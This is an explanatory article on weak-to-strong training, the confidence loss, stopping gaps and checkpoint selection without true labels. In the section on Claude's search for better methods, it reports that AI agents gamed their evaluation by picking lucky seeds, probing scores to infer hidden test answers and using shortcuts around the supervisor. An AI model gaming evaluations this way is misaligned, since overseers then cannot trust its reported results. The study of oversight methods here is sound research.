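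$$L_{\text{conf}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f_t(x)\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the student's probability of "yes" on question $x$, and $f_w(x)$ is the supervisor's. The term $\hat f_t(x)$ is the student's current answer, which is 1 if $f(x)$ is above a threshold $t$ and 0 otherwise. CE is cross-entropy, the standard penalty for giving the target answer a low probability. Training with this loss is equivalent to training on the blended target $(1-\alpha)f_w(x)+\alpha\hat f_t(x)$.

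Suppose the supervisor wrongly gives "yes" a probability of 70%, while the student gives it 20%, which is below the threshold. Ordinary training pulls the student toward 70%, the wrong answer. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the target is 35%, and with $\alpha = 0.75$ it is 17.5%, so the student can keep answering "no". Once the student's answer rounds to "no", the target cannot exceed $1-\alpha$, however high the supervisor's probability is.

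The weight $\alpha$ starts at 0 and rises linearly over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The student therefore learns almost entirely from the weak labels at first, which presumably gives it time to learn which task to perform before its own answers get much weight.

The threshold $t$ changes with each batch so that exactly half of the examples lie above it, because the datasets had about as many "yes" as "no" answers. With a fixed threshold, a student biased toward "yes" could reinforce that bias until it answered "yes" to everything. Burns and colleagues found that this balancing usually made little difference but helped significantly in a few settings. They consider it practical only for tasks with few possible answers.

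The loss protects the student's wrong answers as well as its right ones. When student and supervisor disagree on a two-way question, exactly one of them is right. In the earlier notation, the student is right and the supervisor wrong on a share $(1-w)e$ of all questions, and the reverse holds on a share $w(1-c)$. The difference is

$$(1-w)e - w(1-c) = A - w,$$

so the student's disagreements are right more often than wrong exactly when the student is already more accurate than its supervisor. This may be why the loss did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students, which have less of a lead to protect.

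### What the loss changed in 2023

The next table combines the published results for students much larger than their supervisors. The PGRs are medians for the smallest supervisor and the largest student, but the stopping gaps cover large size differences in general, so the remainders are rough.

| | Ordinary training | Confidence loss |
|---|---|---|
| PGR | About 25% | Nearly 80% |
| Stopping gap | About 15 points | About 5 points |
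| Remainder | About 60 points | About 15 points |

Stopping at the best checkpoint would have raised ordinary training to a PGR of only about 40%. The confidence loss reached nearly 80% without it, so most of its benefit could not have come from any stopping rule, perhaps because ordinary students had already copied many errors by their best checkpoint.

The stopping gap fell from 15 to 5 points, which suggests that the loss reduces copying late in training. The gap could also be smaller because the student copied errors from the start, but then its PGR should have been low. Instead PGR rose, and the students agreed less with their supervisors' wrong answers. Selection bias inflates both gaps, so it probably explains little of the difference between them.

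But a stopping gap does not show which remedy will work. Burns and colleagues also tried stronger weight decay, dropout and low-rank fine-tuning, all of which restrict how a student can fit its labels, and found no significant improvement. Adding random noise to the weak labels made students reproduce those labels less well, especially early in training, but did not improve the final students. The team did not fully tune these methods, so they may work better than they did in these trials.

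### Later tests of the confidence loss

EleutherAI tested the loss in 2024 with its pair of small open models and found that it did better than ordinary training on 16 of 21 datasets. The improvement was not statistically significant in a test of the average difference ($p = 0.135$) or in one based on ranked differences ($p = 0.079$). Counting wins alone would look more convincing, since 16 or more wins out of 21 would happen by chance only about 1.3% of the time. The weaker results from the other two tests imply that on some of the five datasets where the loss did worse, the gap was large compared with its wins. EleutherAI had expected a small effect because the 2023 results showed little benefit for models of roughly these sizes.

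Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested a larger difference in model size. They trained Qwen-14B for two epochs on labels from either GPT-2 or Qwen-1.8B, using three of the original language datasets. The "lead" in this table is the ordinary student's accuracy minus its supervisor's, in percentage points.

| Supervisor | Dataset | Lead | PGR, ordinary training | PGR, confidence loss |
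|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ (science) | 13.2 | 46.0% | 61.0% |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA (everyday reasoning) | 4.8 | 21.4% | 27.5% |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ (reading comprehension) | 1.0 | 3.9% | −10.8% |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 4.3 | 44.8% | 59.4% |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 2.2 | 21.2% | 20.9% |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 1.9 | 17.6% | 32.9% |

With GPT-2 as supervisor, the loss helped most where the student had the largest lead and did harm where the student had almost no lead. That fits the argument about disagreements. The results with Qwen-1.8B fit it less well, since the student's lead was smallest on BoolQ but the gain was largest there.

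Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, mostly studied supervisors trained on a different kind of data from the student's. On Amazon product reviews, the confidence loss gave a lower PGR than ordinary training in all five settings, including two where the data matched. The largest drop in PGR, from 52.6% to 27.4%, amounted to only 0.4 points of accuracy, because the ceiling was 1.7 points above the supervisor. On medical exam questions, the confidence loss raised PGR from 17.9% to 30.5% with a 7-billion-parameter student and barely changed it with a 70-billion-parameter one.

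*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) found that the loss modestly improved GPT-2 reward models at recognising the less harmful of two replies.

The loss helps with some models and tasks, but none of these tests came close to the jump from 25% to 80%. They also used much smaller differences in compute than the largest in 2023. None seems to report the best checkpoint by true labels, so the evidence that the loss shrinks the stopping gap still comes from the original experiments.

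### Timing was not the main problem in reward modelling

The students in the original reward-modelling experiments ended training with a PGR of roughly 10%, about 90 points short of full recovery. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 5 of those points. Generative finetuning, which changes neither the weak labels nor the stopping rule, added 10 to 20. Even with both, the students remained 60 to 70 points short. Burns and colleagues list the difference between reward modelling and the language tasks as an open question.

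A large remaining gap can shrink when the training changes. On their own chat-preference task, Wen and colleagues reached a PGR of only 0.23 by tuning existing methods, but their AI agents found a method that reached 0.97 with the same two models. The agents' unlimited checks against true labels probably inflated that result. When the researchers tried another of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it added 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

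Uzunoğlu and colleagues nearly closed the shortfall for OLMo2 13B by training only on the weak labels that a separate network rated as most likely to be correct. The student's accuracy rose from 74.7% to 80.9%, compared with 81.2% after training on true labels. Neither team seems to have measured the effect of early stopping on true labels, so stopping at a better time might have achieved part of these gains.

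### A small gap has several possible causes

A stopping gap of zero is hard to interpret, as three hypothetical students illustrate. Their supervisor is right 60% of the time and their ceiling is 80%. Each student agrees with the supervisor most at the final checkpoint.

| Student | Early accuracy | Middle | Final | Stopping gap | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies few errors | 70% | 77% | 78% | 0 | 90% |
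| Copies errors from the start | 59% | 60% | 61% | 0 | 5% |
| Is still improving when training ends | 60% | 64% | 68% | 0 | 40% |

In the second case, early stopping doesn't help because training never produces a good checkpoint. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* describes this outcome in a simplified model, where a poorly pretrained student's error stays at or above the supervisor's throughout training.

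A gap can also look small because the researcher saved the first checkpoint too late. This is most likely with very simple errors, such as wrong labels on the longest prompts, because students learn them quickly. If accuracy peaks at step 40 and the first checkpoint comes at step 100, the researcher never measures the peak.

A researcher who has true labels can learn more by tracking $e$, the student's accuracy on the questions that the supervisor gets wrong. For two-way questions, it follows from accuracy and agreement:

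$$e = \frac12 + \frac{A-G}{2(1-w)}.$$

In the opening example, $e$ is 42.5% at step 100, 40% at step 200 and 27.5% at step 600. The drop after step 200 causes the stopping gap. But the student already gave the supervisor's wrong answer on 57.5% of these questions at step 100, and the gap does not reflect those mistakes. The researcher can check how the ceiling model does on the same questions to find out whether the student copied the mistakes or could not have answered correctly anyway.

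### The bound holds for one training run

The learning rate controls how far each update moves the student's weights, and researchers usually lower it gradually over the planned length of training. It is still high at step 200 of an 800-step run, but it would be close to zero by the end of a run planned for 200 steps. Lowering the rate this far often makes a model more accurate, so the shorter run might reach 70% in the opening example, above the supposed limit of 68%, even though the researcher changed only the planned length. A different random seed or order of examples could also change the limit.

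"Better timing" and "different training" are therefore not fully separate. A researcher can see how much the bound depends on the schedule by training several students with different planned lengths and seeds and comparing the best checkpoint of each.

The strong ceiling also comes from a particular training run, and students sometimes exceed it. In tests by Uzunoğlu and colleagues, Qwen3 1.7B scored 75.0% after training on filtered weak labels and 74.8% after training on true labels, so its remainder would be slightly negative.

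### The gap does not show what the model knows

Burns and colleagues describe the strong ceiling as intuitively "everything the strong model knows", but one of their own experiments shows that a student's answers can understate what it has learned. They trained linear classifiers on the internal features of large models, using true labels, and compared them with fine-tuning on several language tasks:

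| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Classifier on the original model, trained on true labels | 72% |
| Model fine-tuned on weak labels, then a classifier trained on true labels | 78% |
| Model fine-tuned on true labels | 82% |

The 78% was noticeably higher than the accuracy of the weakly trained students' own answers. Fine-tuning on weak labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the models' features, even though the students often gave wrong ones. So when a student's accuracy falls late in training, it may have started to answer differently while keeping the information it needs to be right. The experiment does not compare early and late checkpoints, so it does not show whether this happens.

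PGR also doesn't show how much a student knew before training, because it measures progress from the supervisor's accuracy. The OLMo2 13B student trained on unfiltered weak labels had a PGR of 83%, but it was already 73.8% accurate without fine-tuning. Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculate that weak labels gave it only 12% of the improvement that true labels did. In the 2023 chess experiments, some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning, so a search for the best checkpoint should include step 0.

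EleutherAI suggested that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already draw out nearly all of the strong model's knowledge of the language tasks tested, because none of the changes it tried helped consistently. Those failures are weak evidence, since an untried method might have worked. Wen and colleagues reported a large improvement on chat preferences, which shows that a few failed attempts do not establish a limit, although their task and models were different.

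### Results may not carry over to tasks without known answers

Researchers can measure a stopping gap only on tasks where they have the answers, and these tasks may differ from the ones that people cannot check. For example, the student's pretraining data probably contained questions much like those in the science dataset. Burns and colleagues call this pretraining leakage. If a future model's most advanced knowledge never appears so directly in its training text, that knowledge may be harder to draw out with weak labels. The early rise in accuracy might then be smaller, leaving less for early stopping to preserve.

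To test whether weak-to-strong training depends on such leakage, they used AlexNet, an older image classifier, to supervise DINO models, which had learned from images without labels. The students recovered 58% of the performance gap with one DINO model and 42% with another. A student can therefore beat its supervisor without such leakage, but the experiment did not measure a stopping gap.

Even a modest change in the data can reverse a result. Jeon and colleagues found that students beat their supervisor on ordinary ImageNet photographs but did worse than it on 11 of 19 kinds of corrupted image. The indistinguishable situations constructed by Li and Cai show that an overseer could not always detect such a reversal from the weak labels.

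## Why is ground-truth stopping not a valid method for real oversight?

An overseer cannot use ground-truth stopping because it requires correct answers to questions that nobody can answer. If experts can supply some of those answers, the overseer will usually gain more by training the student on them than by using them to choose a checkpoint. Burns and colleagues wrote that stopping on true labels "does not constitute a valid method". The same problem affects any result for which a researcher used true labels to choose the learning rate, the length of training or the method itself.

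### The overseer lacks the labels that matter

One objection is that some true labels nearly always exist. A company could pay security experts to spend days reviewing a few hundred pieces of code that its usual reviewers cannot judge, then use the experts' verdicts to choose a checkpoint.

But the questions that experts can answer are likely to be the easier ones, and the best checkpoint for easy questions may be a poor one for hard questions. In the earlier example, the student's accuracy rose from 90% to 95% between the two checkpoints where the supervisor was right, and fell from 50% to 20% where the supervisor was wrong. If these figures hold for both easy and hard questions, but the supervisor is right more often on the easy ones, the later checkpoint can be better on easy questions and worse on hard ones.

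| Questions | Supervisor's accuracy | Student at the earlier checkpoint | Student at the later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, labelled by experts | 90% | 86% | 87.5% |
| Hard, with no true labels | 70% | 78% | 72.5% |

The experts' labels are all correct, but they favour the later checkpoint, which is 5.5 points less accurate on the hard questions.

Something similar happens in image recognition. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) studies models that train on several kinds of data, called domains, and then have to work on a new one. For each algorithm, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 20 models with different settings and compared ways of choosing among them. One of their datasets, Terra Incognita, contains wildlife photographs from automatic cameras at different locations. With ordinary training, the model that did best on fresh photographs from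 the training locations was 47.2% accurate at a new location, while the model chosen with labels from the new location was 52.7% accurate. Luck in the selection cannot explain the difference, because they scored the models on different photographs from the ones they used to choose.

The objection succeeds if experts can label a random sample of the hard questions, however slowly. The overseer then has true labels for hard questions and has to decide how to use them.

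### Training on the same labels usually helps more

Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Weaker Than You Think* on eight language datasets whose weak labels came mostly from simple rules, such as keyword searches. Several sophisticated existing methods for learning from such labels relied on validation sets with true labels to decide when to stop and which settings to use, although they appeared to need only weak labels for training.

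Zhu and colleagues instead fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, directly on the validation sets. They trained for 6,000 steps with one fixed group of settings and no early stopping. This approach beat the sophisticated methods in all but one case.

Some of the validation sets had thousands of examples, so the team repeated the test with smaller ones. The next table compares training on the true labels with using them only to choose settings and a stopping point for COSINE, one of the best weak-label methods.

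| Task | True labels needed before training on them did better |
|---|---|
| Classifying texts | About 10 per class on three of four datasets |
| Classifying relations between words | Often 10 to 20 per class |
| Finding names in news articles (CoNLL-03) | 50 sentences |
| Finding names in varied texts (OntoNotes) | 400 sentences |

With fewer than five true labels per class, using them for validation worked better than training on them. This result is the strongest argument for stopping on true labels. A handful of examples may be too few to teach a model the task but enough to show that one checkpoint is much worse than another.

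Zhu and colleagues also replaced the true validation labels with weak ones. All of the methods then barely beat the weak labels and did no better than with randomly chosen settings. Much of the methods' apparent success had therefore come from the true labels. Weak labels worked better for selection in the 2023 weak-to-strong experiments, where stopping on them still gave about a third of the possible improvement.

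The overseer can also train on the weak labels first and then on the true ones. This improved most of the methods and helped ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels the most. With 50 true labels per class, or 500 sentences for the name-finding tasks, adding weak labels improved results by less than 1% over the true labels alone on six of the eight datasets.

The second stage of training helped substantially less when more than 70% of the true labels agreed with the weak ones, since labels that agree do little to correct the supervisor's errors. If experts can label only easy questions, which the supervisor mostly gets right, their labels will be less useful for both training and stopping.

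Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, reproduced these results but argued that the datasets were too easy, with few classes and balanced labels. They built harder tasks and measured how many true labels it took before training on those alone caught up with methods that also used weak labels. It took more than 1,000 on bank customers' queries (77 classes) and on Amazon reviews (31 classes). On unfair clauses in terms of service, training on true labels alone did not catch up even when it used all 200 available labels. On a dataset about chemicals and proteins, better labelling rules raised the number of true labels needed from about 800 to 1,600.

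These numbers look less striking per class, since 1,000 labels for 77 classes is only about 13 each. They also aren't a reason to save true labels for validation. In the study, the best way to use weak labels was usually to train on them first and then on the true labels. Even the version trained only on weak labels used true labels to decide when to stop.

### How to divide a labelling budget

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied a similar question in weak-to-strong training itself. They trained Llama 3 8B on yes-or-no language tasks, first with weak labels from a small Qwen model and then with true labels. They assumed that a true label cost $1 and a weak label $0.10. Each stage used validation labels of its own kind for early stopping, and these counted toward the budget. This table shows the best mix of labels they found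 for each budget.

| Budget | Share of labels that were weak | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

With a budget of $257, the best mix is roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 true ones. With less money, the overseer should buy only weak labels, because the student would learn little from so few true ones. With much more money, weak labels are no longer worth buying.

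More capable students seem to need fewer true labels. GPT-4o mini reached 92% on a set of exam questions after fine-tuning on 10 true labels, the minimum that OpenAI's service accepted. But OpenAI had already trained that model to answer questions, so its size may not be why it needed so few labels.

Mallen and Belrose did not test a student that trains only on weak labels and uses true labels to decide when to stop. When there are very few true labels, using them for stopping might work better than training on them, as it did for Zhu and colleagues. A fair test would give both approaches the same labels. Comparing ground-truth stopping with a method that has no true labels is unfair because it ignores the labels used for stopping.

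### A few bits of information can change the result

A defender of ground-truth stopping might reply that it takes very little information from the true labels. Choosing one of 20 checkpoints reveals at most

$$\log_2 20 \approx 4.3 \text{ bits},$$

whereas training on 1,000 yes-or-no labels could use up to 1,000 bits. On this view, the student learned almost everything from weak labels, and its score is close to what weak labels alone can achieve.

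The number of bits limits how much luck can inflate the score, but not how much real accuracy the choice can add. With only 20 candidates, luck can't inflate the score much. But in the opening example, choosing among four checkpoints takes only two bits and raises PGR from 30% to 40%.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found a much larger effect when choosing among 20 models. In Colored MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in two classes, an image's colour helps predict its class, but the relationship changes in the new domain. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is a training method meant to make models ignore such unreliable clues. The table compares IRM with ordinary training, both when models are chosen on the training domains and when they are chosen on true labels from the new domain.

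| Training method | Colored MNIST, chosen on training domains | Colored MNIST, chosen on new domain | Average of seven datasets, chosen on training domains | Average of seven datasets, chosen on new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.0% | 58.5% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| IRM | 51.8% | 70.2% | 66.0% | 69.2% |

On Colored MNIST, where random guessing would score 50%, IRM scored 51.8% when the model was chosen without labels from the new domain and 70.2% when it was chosen with them, even though that choice used at most 4.3 bits of information from the new domain. IRM led ordinary training on average only because of this dataset. Without it, ordinary training would lead under both ways of choosing. Someone who saw only the results chosen with labels from the new domain might adopt IRM, then get 51.8% on Colored MNIST because they had no such labels.

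This problem is separate from selection bias. Even if the chosen checkpoint's score is unbiased, the overseer could not have chosen that checkpoint.

### Less visible uses of true labels

A researcher can use true labels to choose how long a student trains, as in ground-truth stopping, without stopping any run early. For example, they could train students for 100, 200, 600 and 800 steps and publish the result for whichever length gave the highest true accuracy. They could still truthfully report that every student is a final checkpoint.

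The same applies to the learning rate, the weight on the confidence loss, and the threshold for discarding doubtful weak labels. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that choosing such settings is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model. They conclude that an algorithm for new domains is incomplete until its inventors specify how to choose its settings without labels from those domains. By the same reasoning, a weak-to-strong method should come with a rule for choosing its settings from weak labels alone.

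Even an otherwise careful study can use true labels this way. Mallen and Belrose counted every label used for training and validation, but they found the best mix for each budget by comparing the students' accuracy on true labels. An overseer who had to choose a mix in advance might do worse.

Researchers can also use true labels to choose between methods. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, the confidence loss worked best on language tasks, generative finetuning on reward modelling, and bootstrapping on chess. In bootstrapping, the supervisor trains a slightly larger model, which then labels data for a larger one, and so on up to the final student. This improved the largest chess students in particular, but in preliminary tests it helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. An overseer with a new kind of task would not know which of the three methods to use.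 The team presented them as proofs of concept and noted that none worked in every setting.

Holding out GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets was a sound safeguard. An overseer could copy it by developing a method on tasks with known answers and then applying it unchanged to tasks without them, but how well this works depends on how similar the tasks are. Good results on held-out language datasets support using the confidence loss on similar language datasets, but they are much weaker evidence for using it on chess, reward modelling, or questions that no person can answer.

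### Rules for limiting access

Domain generalization researchers use the term "oracle selection" for choosing a model with labels from the new domain, and they have developed rules for reporting it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz wrote that "we do not consider this a valid benchmarking methodology". They still published oracle results, but labelled them as such and limited each algorithm to 20 evaluations on the new domain, one for each combination of settings. They also ruled out early stopping on the new domain's labels, because comparing checkpoints within a run would have required many more evaluations. Instead, they trained each model for a fixed number of steps and considered only its final checkpoint.

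The limit was meant to prevent meaningless results, since a researcher with free access could train on the new domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also suggested adding random noise to each reported score, which makes it harder to learn much from checking the scores repeatedly.

Later work kept some of these limits. *WOODS* (2022), a collection of tests on data that varies over time, allows one evaluation on the new domain per training run. Its version of oracle selection uses one part of the new domain's data to choose the model and another to score it. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) recommends testing on several new domains at once, because settings that happen to suit one are less likely to suit all of them.

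That paper also measures how much accuracy oracle selection adds over ordinary selection and treats the difference as possible leakage of test information. The stopping gap is the same kind of quantity. If a researcher reports only the higher score as a method's performance, that score overstates what an overseer could get by the size of the gap.

### Claude's search for better methods

Limits on access become more important when AI agents do the tuning. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 searched for weak-to-strong methods for five days. The search took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. The researchers removed all training and test labels from the agents' workspaces, but the agents had unlimited access to PGR scores, so the researchers wrote that "essentially our test set is a validation set".

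Agents still obtained information from the hidden labels. They picked lucky random seeds, and they compared scores from slightly different submissions to work out the correct answers to individual test questions. They also found shortcuts on mathematics and coding tasks that bypassed the weak supervisor. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the work, states that the researchers detected and disqualified the entries that used such shortcuts.

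Several of the methods the agents found run without true labels. One, with a PGR of 0.93 on chat preferences, adjusts the student to prefer the same reply when the two replies swap places. Anyone can check this consistency without knowing which reply is better. An overseer could therefore apply the finished method to a new task, but could not have repeated the search that found it, because every score depended on true labels.

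This makes the highest PGR of 0.97 a poor estimate of what an overseer would get on a new task. The tests on other tasks are more informative. The researchers applied the two best methods, unchanged, to checking answers in mathematics and code. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still twice that of the best method tuned by people. The other had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse. It relied heavily on the strong model's answers before any training, which were much less accurate on code.

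Even these tests may have used true labels, because the researchers allowed themselves to adjust the methods' settings for the new tasks. If they chose the settings by comparing PGR scores, which are calculated from true labels, an overseer without those labels might get lower results.

One of the agents' methods brought no clear improvement on Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's summary calls this method the agents' most effective, but the full report gives its PGR on chat preferences as only 0.78. The method estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, partly from which reply the strong model already prefers, and corrects the labels accordingly. On Anthropic's production data, the strong model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that a better way of asking the model for its preferences would have helped. They conclude that the agents' ideas tend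 to depend on features of the data and models used in the search.

The search was still useful, since at least one method carried over to two new tasks. People can look for methods on tasks with known answers and then use them where the answers are unknown. The reported score should come from a new task, with every setting fixed in advance.

### A test of validity

A researcher can check any weak-to-strong procedure by asking whether the overseer could have run every step, including choosing the method and settings, without the true labels. An experimenter can still use true labels to score the finished student once all the choices are final, because that scoring is not part of the procedure. If the experimenter changes something because of the score and tries again, the scoring becomes part of the procedure.

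Expert labels are acceptable if the overseer could really obtain them for the questions that matter. Any competing method should then have the same labels and be allowed to train on them.

| Procedure | Could the overseer run it? |
|---|---|
| Keep the checkpoint that agrees best with held-out weak labels | Yes |
| Keep the checkpoint that is most accurate on the test labels | No |
| Try several training lengths and keep the most accurate student | No |
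| Choose a method for each task by comparing PGR scores on that task | No |
| Fix the method and settings on other tasks with known answers, then apply them unchanged | Yes, though they may not suit the new task |
| Train on weak labels, then on a few hundred expert labels | Yes, if experts can answer those questions |

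## What could an overseer use instead?

An overseer without true labels can fix the training length in advance, watch how stable the student's predictions are, or stop once the student fits the weak labels to a set degree. Researchers have tested the last two rules mainly on mislabelled images. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the stopping gap any of the three recovers when a weaker model supplies the labels. The overseer could also improve the weak labels so that timing matters less. This has produced large gains in weak-to-strong training, though one of the most successful methods needs true labels from a related task.

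| Substitute | What the overseer consults | True labels needed | How structured errors could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed training length | Nothing, or results on similar tasks | None, or only on the similar tasks | The student learns simple errors before the set time |
| Label Wave | Changes in the student's own predictions | None | The student adopts errors while its predictions stay stable |
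| Noise-rate rule | Training error and the supervisor's error rate | Enough to estimate the error rate | The student fits wrong labels before it has fitted all the correct ones |
| Small trusted sample | Accuracy on a few hundred questions | Yes, on the task itself | The sample misses the kind of question the supervisor gets wrong |
| Two-stage filtering | How often a model repeats the same answer | None, except to tune the thresholds | The supervisor gives the same wrong answer every time |
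| Trust function | The supervisor's internal activations | Yes, usually on a related task | The errors differ from those on the related task |
| Weighting several supervisors | One student per supervisor and a trusted sample | Yes, on the task itself | All the supervisors make the same error |

### A training length set in advance

The simplest rule is to fix the number of training steps in advance and keep the final checkpoint. The overseer doesn't use any labels to choose the checkpoint, so wrong labels cannot affect the choice. But the overseer has to know how long to train, and one epoch was already too long for the larger reward-modelling students in OpenAI's 2023 experiments.

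The overseer could make a better guess from similar tasks with known answers. It would train the same student on the same supervisor's labels for those tasks, note when the student's accuracy peaked on each, and stop training on the new task at a typical peak time. Nobody seems to have tested how well this works in weak-to-strong training.

The main risk is that the new task has a different kind of error. In *How does Early Stopping Help Generalization against Label Noise?*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2020) trained the same network on the same images with 40% of the labels wrong. The network memorised wrong labels sooner when all the mislabelled images in a class got the same wrong label than when the wrong labels were spread evenly across classes. In the 2023 experiments, students learned wrong labels on the longest prompts much faster than they learned a real weak model's errors. A training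 length that suits irregular errors could therefore be far too long for a supervisor with one simple bias.

Stopping too early can lower PGR more than stopping too late. In the opening example, PGR is 40% when training stops at 200 steps and 30% at 600, but only 20% at 100, which is worse than the 25% at the end of training. The overseer can estimate this risk by leaving out one known task at a time, choosing a training length from the others, and scoring the student on the task left out. The learning-rate schedule should be the same on every task, since it affects when accuracy peaks.

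### Label Wave

Label Wave, the method in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, uses only the student's own predictions to decide when to stop:

1. After each epoch, record the student's prediction for every training example.
2. Count how many predictions have changed since the previous epoch.
3. Average this count over the last few epochs to smooth it.
4. Save a checkpoint whenever the average reaches a new low.
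5. Stop after a set number of epochs without a new low, and keep the saved checkpoint.

If $\hat y_i^{\,t}$ is the prediction for example $i$ after epoch $t$, the count and its average over $k$ epochs are

$$PC_t = \sum_i \mathbb{1}\big[\hat y_i^{\,t} \neq \hat y_i^{\,t-1}\big], \qquad PC'_t = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} PC_{t-j}.$$

Here is an invented run with 10,000 training examples and an average over two epochs:

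| Epoch | Predictions changed | Average of last two counts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| 4 | 1,400 | 1,700 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| 6 | 1,100 | 1,050 |
| 7 | 1,500 | 1,300 |
| 8 | 1,900 | 1,700 |

With a patience of two epochs, training stops after epoch 8 and the overseer keeps the checkpoint from epoch 6. The unsmoothed count was lowest at epoch 5, so smoothing moved the chosen checkpoint one epoch later.

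The method relies on a pattern the paper found in image classifiers. While a network learns simple patterns, its predictions settle. When it begins to fit wrong labels, its predictions on correctly labelled examples become unstable too. Much later, once it has memorised most individual labels, its predictions settle again, so the rule uses the first minimum rather than a later one.

In 42 settings with different datasets, networks and kinds of label error, Label Wave's checkpoint was within 0.13 to 0.93 points of the best checkpoint's accuracy. Two of the reported averages put Label Wave above the best checkpoint, which is impossible within the same runs, so the smallest differences mean little. Even half a point can matter in weak-to-strong training, because it equals 5 PGR points when the ceiling is 10 points above the supervisor.

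Label Wave also did better than stopping on held-out noisy labels. On CIFAR-10 photographs with 40% random label errors, Label Wave reached 81.6% accuracy, while stopping on held-out labels reached 80.3% with 5% of the data held out and 77.4% with 30%. When the errors depended on the image, Label Wave reached 80.5%, compared with 78.0% for stopping on a held-out 10%. Label Wave needs no validation set, so part of its advantage comes from training on all the data.

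According to the paper's appendix, the method may not find a suitable stopping point when few or no labels are wrong, or when strong regularisation keeps the network from fitting wrong labels. In both cases, the unstable phase may never occur. The paper argues that early stopping may be unnecessary then anyway.

That argument is less reassuring when the weak supervisor's errors are structured, because the student might lose accuracy without becoming unstable. In the earlier two-checkpoint example, the student's accuracy fell from 78% to 72.5% while 125 of its 1,000 answers changed. If those changes were spread evenly over ten epochs, only 12 or 13 answers would change in each. The number of changes per epoch could easily keep falling while the student copied its supervisor's mistakes.

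None of the paper's tests used a weaker model as the supervisor. The wrong labels came from artificial errors, human annotators or the web. An overseer would also have to adapt the method to language models. Large students can peak within the first epoch, so the overseer would have to compare predictions every few hundred steps, which the algorithm allows. If the learning rate falls during training, smaller updates change fewer predictions, so the count could fall even as the student gets worse. The paper's basic setup kept the learning rate constant.

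### Stopping at the supervisor's error rate

An overseer that knows what share of the labels is wrong could use an older rule from Song and colleagues, who stop training when the error on the noisy training labels falls to that share. With 30% wrong labels, training would stop when the network disagreed with 30% of its labels. If the network learned every correct label before any wrong one, it would then be perfectly accurate on the training set.

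Real networks do not learn in such a strict order. In tests on CIFAR images, this rule generally gave worse results than stopping on a validation set of 1,000 correctly labelled images. Song and colleagues suggest that stopping slightly earlier than the rule requires might help.

After the early stop, the network continues training, but only on examples whose label matches most of its predictions over the last ten epochs. With 40% wrong labels, more than 99% of the labels in this set were correct late in training when errors were spread evenly, and more than 94% when each class was commonly mislabeled as one other class. The complete method had a lower test error than four existing methods at most noise rates. But the published results use each run's best test error, so they depend on true labels in the same way as ground-truth stopping.

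Structured errors can make the rule almost uninformative. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of two-way questions, and training stops when the student agrees with it on 70%. As before, let $e$ be the student's accuracy where the supervisor is wrong. The formulas for accuracy and agreement then give

$$A = 0.4 + 0.6e.$$

The student could be anywhere from 40% to 100% accurate on the training questions. If it correctly answers half of the questions the supervisor got wrong, its accuracy is 70%, no better than the supervisor's.

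The 2023 students usually ended training with agreement above their supervisor's accuracy, so this rule would have stopped them earlier, but whether that would have been near their peak is unknown. The overseer would also need some true labels to estimate the supervisor's error rate on the new task. With 500 labels and a true error rate of 30%, the estimate's standard error would be about 2 percentage points.

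### A small trusted sample

If experts can label a random sample of the real task, the overseer can measure the student's accuracy directly. Suppose that two checkpoints differ by 5 points in accuracy, and that exactly one of them is right on 15% of questions. The better checkpoint is then the only correct one on 10% of questions, and the worse one on 5%. The number of labels needed to detect the difference at the 5% significance level with 80% power is

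$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.15-0.05^2)}{0.05^2} \approx 460.$$

The two constants come from the significance level and the power. The calculation assumes that both checkpoints answer the same questions. With a separate random sample of questions for each, the overseer would need more than 1,000 labels per checkpoint.

An overseer who only has to choose a checkpoint does not need a statistically significant difference. This table gives the approximate chance of choosing the better of two checkpoints when exactly one is right on 15% of questions:

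| True labels | Checkpoints 5 points apart | Checkpoints 2 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 72% | 59% |
| 50 | 82% | 64% |
| 100 | 90% | 70% |
| 200 | 97% | 77% |
| 460 | Over 99% | 87% |

One hundred labels are enough to avoid most large mistakes, but reliably detecting a 2-point difference would take about 2,900. Comparing many checkpoints makes it more likely that one scores highest by chance, so the overseer should compare only a few, spaced well apart. With more than a handful of labels per class, training on them is often better than using them to choose a checkpoint.

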